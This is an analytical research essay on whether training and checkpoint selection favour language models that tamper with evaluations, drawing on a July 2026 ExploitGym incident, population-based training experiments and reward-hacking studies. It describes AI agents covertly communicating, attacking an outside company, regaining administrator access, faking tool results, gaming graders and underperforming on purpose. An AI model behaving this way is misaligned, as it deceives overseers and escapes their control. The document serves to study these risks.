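The extra reward cancels, and each attempt has the same advantage as before.

With rewards of 0 or 1, as in the command-line study by Li and colleagues, the rewards can't all rise by the same amount if some are already 1. A fully shared inflation turns every reward into 1 and every advantage into 0. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts one after another, that the first two pass honestly, and that the fifth tampers with the verifier. The advantages depend on who gets the benefit:

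| Attempts | No inflation | Only attempt 5 gains | Attempts 5 to 8 gain | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, which pass honestly | +1.73 | +1.29 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 3 and 4, which would fail | −0.58 | −0.77 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 5, which tampers | −0.58 | **+1.29** | **+0.58** | 0 |
| 6 to 8, which would fail | −0.58 | −0.77 | +0.58 | 0 |

If only the fifth attempt benefits from the tampering, the update reinforces tampering as strongly as honest success. If the later attempts benefit too, the update reinforces tampering less than half as much, but it also reinforces whatever the last three attempts did wrong. If all eight attempts pass, the update doesn't reinforce tampering, but it doesn't reinforce the two honest passes either.

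Unlike competing checkpoints, all eight attempts come from the same weights, so none is a carrier competing with non-carriers. They differ only in what the model happened to do, and the update changes how likely it is to repeat each action. In both cases, tampering gains no advantage from a benefit shared by everything being compared.

However, the cancellation depends on comparing the attempts with each other. An algorithm that subtracted a fixed 0.25, regardless of the other attempts' rewards, would give all eight passing attempts a positive advantage and reinforce the tampering along with everything else they did.

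### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

During an evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, a large group of AI agents left material that other agents used, although the agents should have had no contact with each other. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent account the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

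About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have done so mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

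#### Costs to one agent and benefits to others

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. These agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer, which would also have helped agents on many other tasks.

Some agents ran experiments that risked their own task to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found several cases in which an agent crashed or ended its own run this way while the rest learned something useful. Such an agent would score worse than if it had done nothing, and the agents that used its results might score better. The loss was often small, however, because the agents that recruited others for these experiments looked for ones with little budget left. They also pressured an agent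 that they thought the scorer would disqualify anyway.

A message board also differs from a deleted file because a message helps only an agent that reads it and acts on it, whereas GenProg's missing files raised every variant's score regardless of what the variant did. If some checkpoints are more likely than others to use such messages, those checkpoints benefit more, and selection can favour that tendency even when it doesn't favour the agent that wrote the message.

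This could matter in training too. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during the training of some of its models, including the research model, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind that model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents began doing this by generalising from training with an official collaboration tool. Its figures don't separate agents that left material from agents that used it, so we can't tell from them which earned more reward.

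#### What outlasted the episodes

On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the shared service with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. Agents set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board. A habit learned then may therefore have remained in the weights after the messages were erased, although agents could also have rediscovered the channel.

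One event resembled the altered grading script described earlier. Beginning on 9 July, an evaluation run replaced a trusted part of a benchmark in shared storage with its own version. Any later evaluation that fetched this part could have received the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The agents that benefited therefore had different weights from those that did the earlier work. The same day, agents took control of parts of a live ExploitGym evaluation, including connection points that other agents were using. OpenAI began stopping the runs about 40 minutes later.

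#### Scores, runs and checkpoints

Neither investigation reports that this shared effort raised a score. OpenAI writes that the models sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders. It also saw attempts to alter records of their tool use, but says none of these affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. It doesn't link these statements specifically to the events of 19 July.

Wijk and colleagues did find false tool results in at least 96 of their transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small tests, though they caution that they could have missed subtler ones. These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless the transcripts and the graders' logs are different records, which neither account makes clear.

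The agents also missed an easier way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject such a flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the flags would have earned full marks. Many of the agents then stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably before submitting anything.

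OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down the known work involving that family of research models and locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint that it had since identified. On 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it discarded or corrected the scores from the affected runs, or whether it used any of them to choose between checkpoints. It describes ExploitGym as a way to measure a model's abilities and plan safeguards, and the main research model was a prototype that it never intended to release. The independent investigation didn't cover OpenAI's remediation plans or how the behaviour arose in training. The incident is direct evidence that one agent's actions can help others with different weights, but there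 is no public record of OpenAI keeping or dropping a checkpoint because of those actions.

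## Can lasting tampering still favour the tamperer's own descendants?

Lasting tampering can still favour carriers if the other candidates that benefit are descendants of the tamperer. Later checkpoints in C's run probably inherit C's tendency, so any points they gain go to carriers.

The earlier example treated C and D as unrelated. Suppose instead that D is a later checkpoint of C's run, while A and B come from another run. If the developer grades D after C has altered the grading script, D still wins with 73 points, but it is now probably a carrier too.

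In that example, D would also have won on honest scores, 63 to B's 62, so the tampering did not change which model was selected. But if B's honest score were 65, B would be the best model, and C's tampering would let D beat it 73 to 65. If D descends from C, the tampering has replaced a non-carrier with a carrier, just as if it had raised only C's own score. If D comes from an unrelated run, the developer still gets a weaker model than B, but not one that is disposed to tamper.

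### Separate and shared evaluation environments

Within a single run, lasting tampering can favour carriers as much as own-score tampering does. Suppose a run produces ten equally able checkpoints, and the tendency to tamper appears in the sixth and persists. If each carrier raises only its own score, checkpoints 6 to 10 all gain. If the sixth permanently alters the grading script, and the developer tests the checkpoints in the order the run produced them, the same five gain. If the gain is large enough, a carrier wins in both cases, whereas with honest scores a carrier would win half the time.

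Whether lasting tampering favours the tamperer's own descendants depends on the order of testing. If the developer tests the checkpoints after the run ends, starting with the newest, the tampering also benefits the older ones, including the five from before the tendency appeared. A checkpoint with the tendency is then selected half the time, the same rate as without tampering.

A sweep adds competitors from other runs. Suppose there are ten equally able runs, only one of which produces carriers, and the developer compares the last checkpoint of each. An earlier checkpoint of the carriers' run has already altered the environment in which the developer tests it, and the change is worth more points than any honest difference between the runs. The result depends on how many runs use that environment:

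| Evaluation environments | Runs that gain | Chance that the carriers' run wins | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one for each run | 1 | 100% | +90 |
| Two, each shared by five runs | 5 | 20% | +10 |
| One, shared by all ten runs | 10 | 10% | 0 |

If each run has its own environment, a lasting change helps only the tamperer's run, which gains as much as a single candidate does from tampering with its own score. If all runs share one environment, the carriers have no advantage. Developers sometimes share infrastructure between models, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 incident.

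Separate runs can also be related. If the developer started D's run from a copy of C, D descends from C even though it has its own seed and settings.

### Hamilton's rule for a changed environment

Biologists have studied the same problem in niche construction, the process by which organisms alter their surroundings (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016, *An introduction to niche construction theory*). A beaver dam can last for generations, and many of the beavers that benefit from it live after the builder has died. Whether selection favours building depends on whether those later beavers are the builder's descendants.

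The starting point is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Selection favours an act that costs the actor something and helps another individual if

$$rb>c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor loses, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the actor's gene than a random member of the population.

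Lehmann (2008), in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations*, extends this reasoning to recipients who live after the actor. His model divides a habitat into many patches with *N* individuals in each. A gene that changes the environment spreads if

$$s+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\ge 1}\sum_k s_{k,t}P_{k,t}>0$$

The term *s* is the gene's effect on the actor's own offspring, and it is negative if the act reduces their number. *sₖ,ₜ* is the effect on the individuals who live in patch *k* after *t* generations, and *Pₖ,ₜ*/*N* is the probability that one of those individuals inherited the gene from the actor. A benefit to later generations therefore favours the gene only to the extent that it reaches the actor's descendants.

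When the number of patches, *n*, is limited, Lehmann replaces *Pₖ,ₜ* with *Pₖ,ₜ* − 1/*n*, which compares the recipients with the whole population. If offspring scatter evenly over all patches, *Pₖ,ₜ* equals 1/*n* everywhere, so later benefits contribute nothing.

The same comparison works for the ten runs in the table. When all ten share an environment, the carriers' run has one tenth of the beneficiaries and one tenth of the candidates, so the difference is zero. When five runs share each environment, the difference is 1/5 − 1/10, or 0.1. When each run has its own environment, it is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. These differences match the changes in the table exactly only because the example assumes equal ability and a decisive gain.

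Lehmann also works out how the result depends on how long a change lasts. If everything is erased between generations, an act that lowers the actor's own fitness cannot spread, because later generations do not benefit from it. A complete reset would likewise prevent the spread of tampering that benefits only later checkpoints. It would not remove the advantage of tampering that raises the candidate's own score, since *s* is then positive.

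The theory is a better guide to the direction of selection than to its strength. Lehmann assumes that mutations have small effects and selection is weak, but a developer who keeps one checkpoint out of fifty selects very strongly.

A harmful change can spread in a similar way. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, extended the theory and found that selection readily favours costly acts that harm individuals living after the actor's death. This can happen when the damage tends to fall in places away from the actor's descendants. The equivalent for checkpoints would be a change that lowers other runs' scores after the carriers' run has moved to a different environment.

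### How population-based training spreads a lineage

Population-based training (PBT) adds to these lines of descent, because it copies weights from one run to another while both are still training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune settings such as the step size during training. Each learner trains by ordinary gradient updates for a while, and the software then ranks the population by score. In one version, the software replaces the weights and settings of a learner in the bottom 20% with those of a random learner from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

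Since the bottom fifth is as large as the top fifth, each top learner gains one copy per round on average. If tampering kept a carrier and all its copies at the top of a population of 100, there would be about 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 carriers after the first five rounds. They would then fill the top fifth, gain up to 20 copies a round, and take over the population after about nine rounds.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, one on generating images and one on playing Atari games. In both, all the final learners descended from a single initial learner, although several other lineages survived for a long time. A tendency that only one initial learner had would therefore have ended up in all the final learners or in none, unless training created or removed it.

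In the game experiments, PBT chose which learners to copy using the average of each learner's last ten training rewards. If a learner could have falsified those rewards, gradient updates would have reinforced the tampering and PBT would have copied its weights. The learners also shared a data store that held their scores and checkpoints, but Jaderberg and colleagues report no attempt to interfere with it by their learners, which could only act in games, translate text or generate images.

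### A game against one's past self

In the experiment closest to selection through descent, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a learner trained to maximise only its present reward would still learn to change its environment for future gain.

At each step the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did one step earlier:

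| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2.

The learner cannot observe its previous action. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and its training algorithm gives future reward a weight of zero. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to defect, because defecting would show that it ignored future reward. A learner failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

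Learners trained in this way almost always passed the test. The team then added PBT as an "outer loop" around the same training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. PBT adjusted the step size and copied weights from the top 20% of learners over the bottom 20%, ranking them by their reward on the last step before each comparison. Large populations with short intervals (few steps between comparisons) often failed the test, even though the rewards and the training algorithm within each learner were the same.

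Krueger and colleagues explain that a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which PBT can then copy. A short interval between comparisons gives PBT more chances to do so and leaves gradient training less time to push the copies back towards defection.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increased the error at the current step but made the other number perfectly predictable at the next. Ordinary training settled on predicting zero, but PBT with large populations often favoured the higher prediction that changed the task.

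According to *Scheming AIs* (2023), anyone who relies on models seeking reward only within the current episode needs to ensure that this limit holds. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future reward to zero, but the comparisons between learners still rewarded acts whose benefit came later.

#### Giving the benefit to another learner

To remove this effect, the team used context swapping, in which each learner had its own copy of the environment but all the learners moved to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperated still lost half a point, but the next learner in that copy received the extra point.

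Hamilton's rule explains the difference. Cooperating has a cost of 1/2 and a benefit of 1, so selection favours it if relatedness, *r*, is greater than 1/2. Without swapping, the recipient is the same learner one step later, and *r* is close to 1. With swapping, the recipient is another member of the population, no more closely related to the cooperator than average, and *r* is close to 0. Ten runs with separate evaluation environments correspond to the case without swapping, and ten runs that share one correspond to the case with swapping.

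Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of learners without PBT, except in a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this exception. Chance may be part of the reason, because the top fifth of such a population is only two learners, and Jaderberg and colleagues found that results varied more in populations of 10 or fewer.

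#### Why an interval of one step is enough

With an interval of 1, PBT compares the learners after every step, so an act and its delayed benefit never fall within the same interval. Yet PBT still favoured cooperation. Krueger and colleagues propose that this happens because a learner's current policy is correlated with its past policy. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, so it tends to have a good starting position and a higher score.

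They give an example with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defection and scores 1/2, because it cooperated on the previous step. PBT copies it over another learner. The copy also scores 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector now scores −1/2. If we apply the same rules for another step, both defectors score −1/2 and the three cooperators score 0, so PBT replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators.

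Checkpoints could show the same correlation. A checkpoint's score may be inflated because its immediate ancestor tampered, even if the checkpoint didn't tamper during its own evaluation. If the weights have hardly changed since then, the checkpoint with the high score still has the tendency to tamper.

Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation with two other algorithms. In one experiment, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if this algorithm needed the later benefit to fall within the interval.

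The other experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. If the learner had cooperated and defected equally often in the past, defecting would look half a point better. But a learner that seldom changes its behaviour mostly gets −1/2 for defecting after it has defected and 0 for cooperating after it has cooperated, so cooperating can look better. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, and the effect still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 steps. With context swapping, none of the learners cooperated most of the time.

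In the Q-learning experiment, Krueger and colleagues gave each learner one artificial memory of defecting after defection and set its initial state as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the learner always learned to defect. The 10 failures therefore show that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that Q-learners with sufficiently optimistic starting estimates move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy. This doesn't replicate the earlier PBT result. The learners give weight to future rewards, so their cooperation doesn't show that selection can bring back an incentive that training was meant to ignore.

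#### A less tidy environment

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in it, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked what they saw. The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning what users liked or by changing which users came back and what they wanted.

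Population-based training (PBT) selected for accuracy among 20 learners every ten steps. Over 20 trials, it reached accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but the users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, PBT caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

Context swapping did not significantly reduce these changes when the team combined it with PBT. They think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the news service diverge and the best predictions in one may be wrong in another. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning worse.

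#### How close this is to tampering

The game resembles evaluation tampering in how descent affects selection. In both, an act changes the environment and the benefit arrives later. Selection favours the act when the benefit goes to the same lineage, but mostly disappears when it goes to others.

But cooperation in this game differs from tampering, because it earns a higher reward under the game's rules and no learner alters how the software calculates that reward. Cooperation is also easy to find, since the learner has only two actions and tries both from the start. A language model might need a long series of correct steps to alter an evaluation and might never discover them. Training even the largest populations, which had 1,000 learners with one adjustable number each, takes far less compute than training a handful of large language models. And PBT copied the best learners repeatedly,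 whereas a developer who picks one checkpoint at the end of a run selects only once.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection between learners can favour an act that training within each learner discourages. It doesn't show how often this happens with language model checkpoints.

### When descendants no longer need to tamper

Once a lasting change is in place, a descendant receives the higher score whether or not it would tamper again. Selection may have favoured the lineage that made the change, but it no longer favours descendants that keep the tendency to tamper over those that lose it.

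*The Durability of Public Goods* (Brown and Taddei, 2007) models a similar separation between a behaviour and its benefits. Cooperators produce a shared resource that decays over time, and everyone's payoff depends on how much of it there is now. When the resource lasts a long time, the payoff depends heavily on what earlier generations did, so a group of defectors can do better than a group of cooperators if it has inherited more of the resource. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a large inherited stock sometimes let cooperators increase for a while, but they always died out in the end.

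Suppose checkpoint C permanently alters the grading script, and each further stretch of training has an illustrative 10% chance of removing the tendency to tamper. After ten more checkpoints, the tendency has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of surviving. All ten checkpoints get inflated scores, so choosing the highest score does not favour those that still have the tendency. The developer might therefore select a distant descendant of C because of C's tampering and still get a model that would not tamper.

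The tendency would disappear faster if it lowered a checkpoint's score. A checkpoint that spends part of its evaluation trying to alter a script that C has already altered has less time for the task, so if time is short, a relative that has lost the tendency may score higher. The descendants of GenProg's answer-deleting program were in a similar position.

Gradient training doesn't necessarily preserve the tendency to tamper either. If the altered grader passes every attempt, a GRPO update doesn't reinforce further tampering. Training on other tasks could still strengthen the tendency, for instance by rewarding similar behaviour.

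The tendency becomes useful again when a descendant is evaluated in an unaltered environment. This could happen because the developer repairs the environment, or because PBT copies the weights into a run with its own environment. In the five-learner example, PBT copied weights between runs but left each environment in place. Checkpoints that still have the tendency can tamper again to raise their scores, which gives them an advantage over those that have lost it. Repairing the environment between evaluations therefore stops one candidate's tampering from inflating another's score, but it also restores the advantage of checkpoints that can tamper each time.

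A longer-lasting change therefore has two opposite effects. It helps more of the tamperer's descendants, which strengthens selection for that lineage, but it also removes their need to repeat the act. In the game Krueger and colleagues used, the benefit of cooperating lasted only one step, so a lineage had to keep cooperating to keep its advantage. This favours keeping the behaviour much more than a single permanent change to a grading script would.

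## Where does the tendency to tamper come from, and how much do candidates differ in it?

A held-out score never updates weights, so selection can only choose among tendencies that training has already produced. The most likely source of a tendency to tamper is reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect reward without doing the task as intended. Experiments from 2026 show that training can make such behaviour dominant, and that repeated runs differ in when this happens. None measured how often different checkpoints tamper with a held-out evaluation.

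### Selecting with a test and training on it

Suppose a developer has many training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developer intends. A test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model, and discards the model if it fails. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

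The test raised the chance from 10% to 50% without changing any model. If none of the methods had produced an aligned model, the developer could not have found one by testing.

Suppose the developer adds the test to training and penalises models that fail. If a small change to the weights would let a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from arithmetic alone, but this one also depends on which changes gradient updates make first.

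*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment showing how training can make a detector unreliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on programming problems and reduced the reward when a detector recognised a shortcut, such as printing the expected answers without computing them. One detector used only the words in the code. At first it scored a shortcut above an honest solution 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had fallen to 14%. By then, most of the model's shortcuts lacked comments, and shortcuts made up 46% of its passing solutions in training. A second detector, which was based on the model's internal states and was not used in that training run, still caught 96% of the shortcuts.

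The line between training and selection is blurrier than the example suggests, however. Developers use validation results to decide what to try next, so later candidates are no longer random draws from a list. Most training objectives also reward some of the behaviour that an alignment test looks for. And training on a test can be worthwhile even if it makes the test less informative. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

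$$\text{odds after the test}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance. If training on the test made it useless, the ratio would drop to 1. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, which is still better than the original 50%.

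Training on a detector doesn't always ruin it. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that combined 22 features of the finished code and tests, the model had not learned to evade the penalty after 240 steps, and only 1.2% of its passes were shortcuts.

### How training makes a rare hack common

GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, can make a rare trick common by reinforcing the attempts in which it fools the verifier.

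*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded this process step by step in 325 runs with two small Qwen3 models. In 305 of the runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the model's code, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and the training software accepted a pass from either the real tests or the model's. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and a pass of either kind earned another 3. A model could therefore get full marks by supplying a test that accepted anything, which is own-score tampering with a training reward. In the other 20 runs, the loophole was that the model could memorise the example answers in the prompt.

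Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Other parts of the training setup also mattered, such as the number of attempts per problem. In their runs, onset tended to come earlier when this number was larger. If one attempt in a thousand is a hack, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

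The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Starting with the easy ones led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest attempts succeed and hacks have little competition. Using a simulator fitted to earlier runs, they picked four orders that looked safer. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

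These experiments show that ordinary reward training can produce a tendency to interfere with tests, without any instruction to cheat. But the environments had a loophole that small models could easily find, and the study tracked hacking only on the training problems.

### Carry-over to held-out tests

The hacking affects checkpoint selection only if it also appears in the held-out evaluation. Jiang and colleagues tested for this every 20 steps on 60 problems kept out of training. Without a penalty, shortcuts made up 82% to 91% of the model's passes on these problems, depending on the training settings (an appendix table gives 93% for one setting). Only 5% to 8% of all attempts passed without a shortcut.

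In one setting without a penalty, 8.3% of attempts passed honestly and 85.1% of the passes were shortcuts, which implies an overall pass rate of about 56%. With a strong penalty, 28.7% of attempts passed honestly and 4.7% of the passes were shortcuts, for an overall rate of about 30%. The overall rates are approximate because these figures are averages over many runs and checkpoints. A developer who ran a sweep including both settings and selected by pass rate would probably have chosen the model without the penalty, although it solved less than a third as many problems honestly.

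The model took shortcuts by printing memorised answers or writing special cases for the visible examples. These shortcuts were not tampering, because the model couldn't change the tests. Printing the expected outputs also counted as success under the prompt in this environment, so a model that did so was not disobeying its instructions. The held-out problems had the same setup as the training problems, so the experiment shows that the shortcuts carried over to new problems, but not whether they would carry over to a new kind of evaluation.

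*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides some evidence that hacking carries over more widely. After reinforcement learning in one environment, models also hacked on two public sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They hacked less often on LeetCode, whose problems are harder, perhaps because the hacks were harder to carry out. Only some models in the study learned to hack, and their true performance levelled off or fell at about the time the hacking began. Such models would need a larger false gain to be selected.

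Reward hacking might also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. A November 2025 Anthropic study examined misalignment that arose this way in production training. OpenAI ran some of that study's evaluations on a model partway through training and found no misaligned behaviour. But this model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking, so there was little that could have led to other misbehaviour.

### Thinking about the grader, across the checkpoints of one run

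OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) compares checkpoints of o3, one of its reasoning models, from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming means reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored when this isn't part of the scenario.

Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, but other kinds of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. The model also reasoned more about reward and searched more often for a grader it assumed was in its environment.

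OpenAI says the rate of successful reward hacking in training "remained very low", but doesn't give a figure. Later checkpoints focused more on the grader, but there is no evidence that they altered more scores.

In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply thinking more about everything. It also got no better at telling real tasks from tests when OpenAI asked it directly. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model may have become more inclined to think about evaluation without becoming better at recognising it. If so, neighbouring stages of a single run can differ in disposition as well as ability, and selection depends on this kind of variation.

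It's unclear whether metagaming makes tampering more likely. On an impossible coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for the requirements. Such reasoning could help a model hide its tampering or persuade it not to try. In the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to reject their ready-made flags.

Later training reduced the tendency on some tests and increased it on another. By the time OpenAI deployed o3, metagaming on the impossible coding task had fallen slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On a test of whether the model would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. But on a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. The transmission term of the Price equation could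 therefore be negative for one behaviour and positive for another in the same model. The large fall in metagaming is also ambiguous, because the model may still have such thoughts but no longer write them down.

OpenAI says that metagaming also increased in more recent runs but gives no comparable figures for them. The study is therefore much more informative about how checkpoints change within a run than about how runs differ.

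### How often cheating works, and how much it adds

Selecting by score favors only cheating that succeeds. The data that Jiang and colleagues collected to build their detectors show how much attempted and successful cheating can differ. Qwen3-8B made 173,561 attempts at programming problems, and its environment let it edit the visible tests in only some of them. Cheating counted as successful if a shortcut passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

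| | Model could edit the tests | Model could not edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 71,817 | 101,744 |
| Attempts with a shortcut | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Shortcuts that succeeded | 4.7% | 78.6% |
| Attempts that passed the visible tests | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| Attempts that passed honestly | 17.0% | 24.3% |

The model took shortcuts about equally often in both environments, but they raised the pass rate by 0.9 percentage points in one and 16.3 in the other. Where the model could edit the tests, nearly all its shortcuts involved editing them, and most of these shortcuts failed. In about 30% of them, the model emptied or gutted the test file and supplied no solution. In the data that the team reserved for testing the detectors, three of the 190 problems accounted for 80% of the successful shortcuts.

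Even a strong tendency to tamper may therefore give a candidate almost no advantage until it can tamper competently. Among checkpoints equally inclined to tamper, selection would favour those that succeed. However, the team prompted the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so these rates are probably much higher than a developer would see in ordinary use.

Without such encouragement, successful cheating can be rare. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had two language models attempt 89 command-line tasks. In the ordinary setup, the model carried out each action it proposed. In the others, it proposed four or eight actions at every step, and a second model picked the one that seemed to make the most progress. An AI judge inspected every attempt that passed and labelled 17 of 2,300 as reward hacking. Thirteen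 exploited the environment or the verifier, and four took answers from outside the environment.

| Actions proposed per step | Passing attempts | Judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4 (0.9%) |
| 4 | 931 | 9 (1.0%) |
| 8 | 939 | 4 (0.4%) |

More choice did not lead to more hacking, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a doubling of the rate. It also provides little evidence about choosing between checkpoints, because the second model compared actions by a single model whose weights never changed, and picked them before any score existed. In one attempt, however, the second model repeatedly picked actions that led to the benchmark's own solution. Bhandari and colleagues think that a selector which looks only for progress may favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

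The 17 cases came from 3,560 attempts, so hacking added at most about half a percentage point to the average pass rate. That would seldom change a choice between checkpoints that differ by two or three points, as in the drawing and harness studies. The two models also cheated at similar rates, in 0.7% and 0.9% of their passes, although one was about ten times the size of the other. If checkpoints differed as little as these two models, own-score tampering would have almost no effect on which one was selected.

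### How much repeated runs differ

Deng and colleagues measured differences between runs most directly. They trained the larger of their two models, which has four billion weights, ten times with each of eight recipes, using a new random seed each time. For each recipe, they split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onset of hacking. They repeated this 100 times, and the medians differed by 23.5% on average.

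Medians of five runs vary less than single runs. If the onsets follow a bell curve, two single runs with the same recipe would differ by nearly twice as much, or roughly 44%. For example, one run might reach the onset at step 100 and another at step 144. A developer who compared them at step 120 would find that the first hacked in about half or more of its attempts and the second in fewer than half.

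Recipes varied widely around this average. The groups differed by 44.5% when training began with the problems on which the model was least likely to hack, and by 8.8% when it began with the easiest. They didn't differ at all with a lower step size. This may be because those runs never reached the onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset.

The point in training when hacking starts also affects how much checkpoints from the same run differ. If a developer saves checkpoints before and after that point, early stopping means choosing between models that seldom hack and models that usually do.

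Runs can differ sharply even at the same stage of training. Jiang and colleagues compared two detectors under a moderate penalty in 16 pairs of runs, using the same seed within each pair. Shortcuts made up 29.8% of held-out passes with one detector and 38.8% with the other, but the interval for the difference ran from −36.3 to +17.6 percentage points. If this is a 95% interval, the difference within a pair had a standard deviation of about 55 points. Since a share can't go below 0% or above 100%, this spread suggests that shortcuts made up most of the passes in some runs and very few in others.

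The size of the penalty made an even clearer difference. Shortcuts made up 1% to 5% of passes with a weight of 10, but with a weight of 0.5 they made up 81% for one detector and 53% for the other. This is partly because cheating still earned much more than failing at the lower weight. A pass earns 1 point, and the first detector gave a typical shortcut a score of 0.88, so the model kept 1 − 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.56 points, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. A sweep over penalty weights could therefore include both models that cheat heavily and models that hardly cheat.

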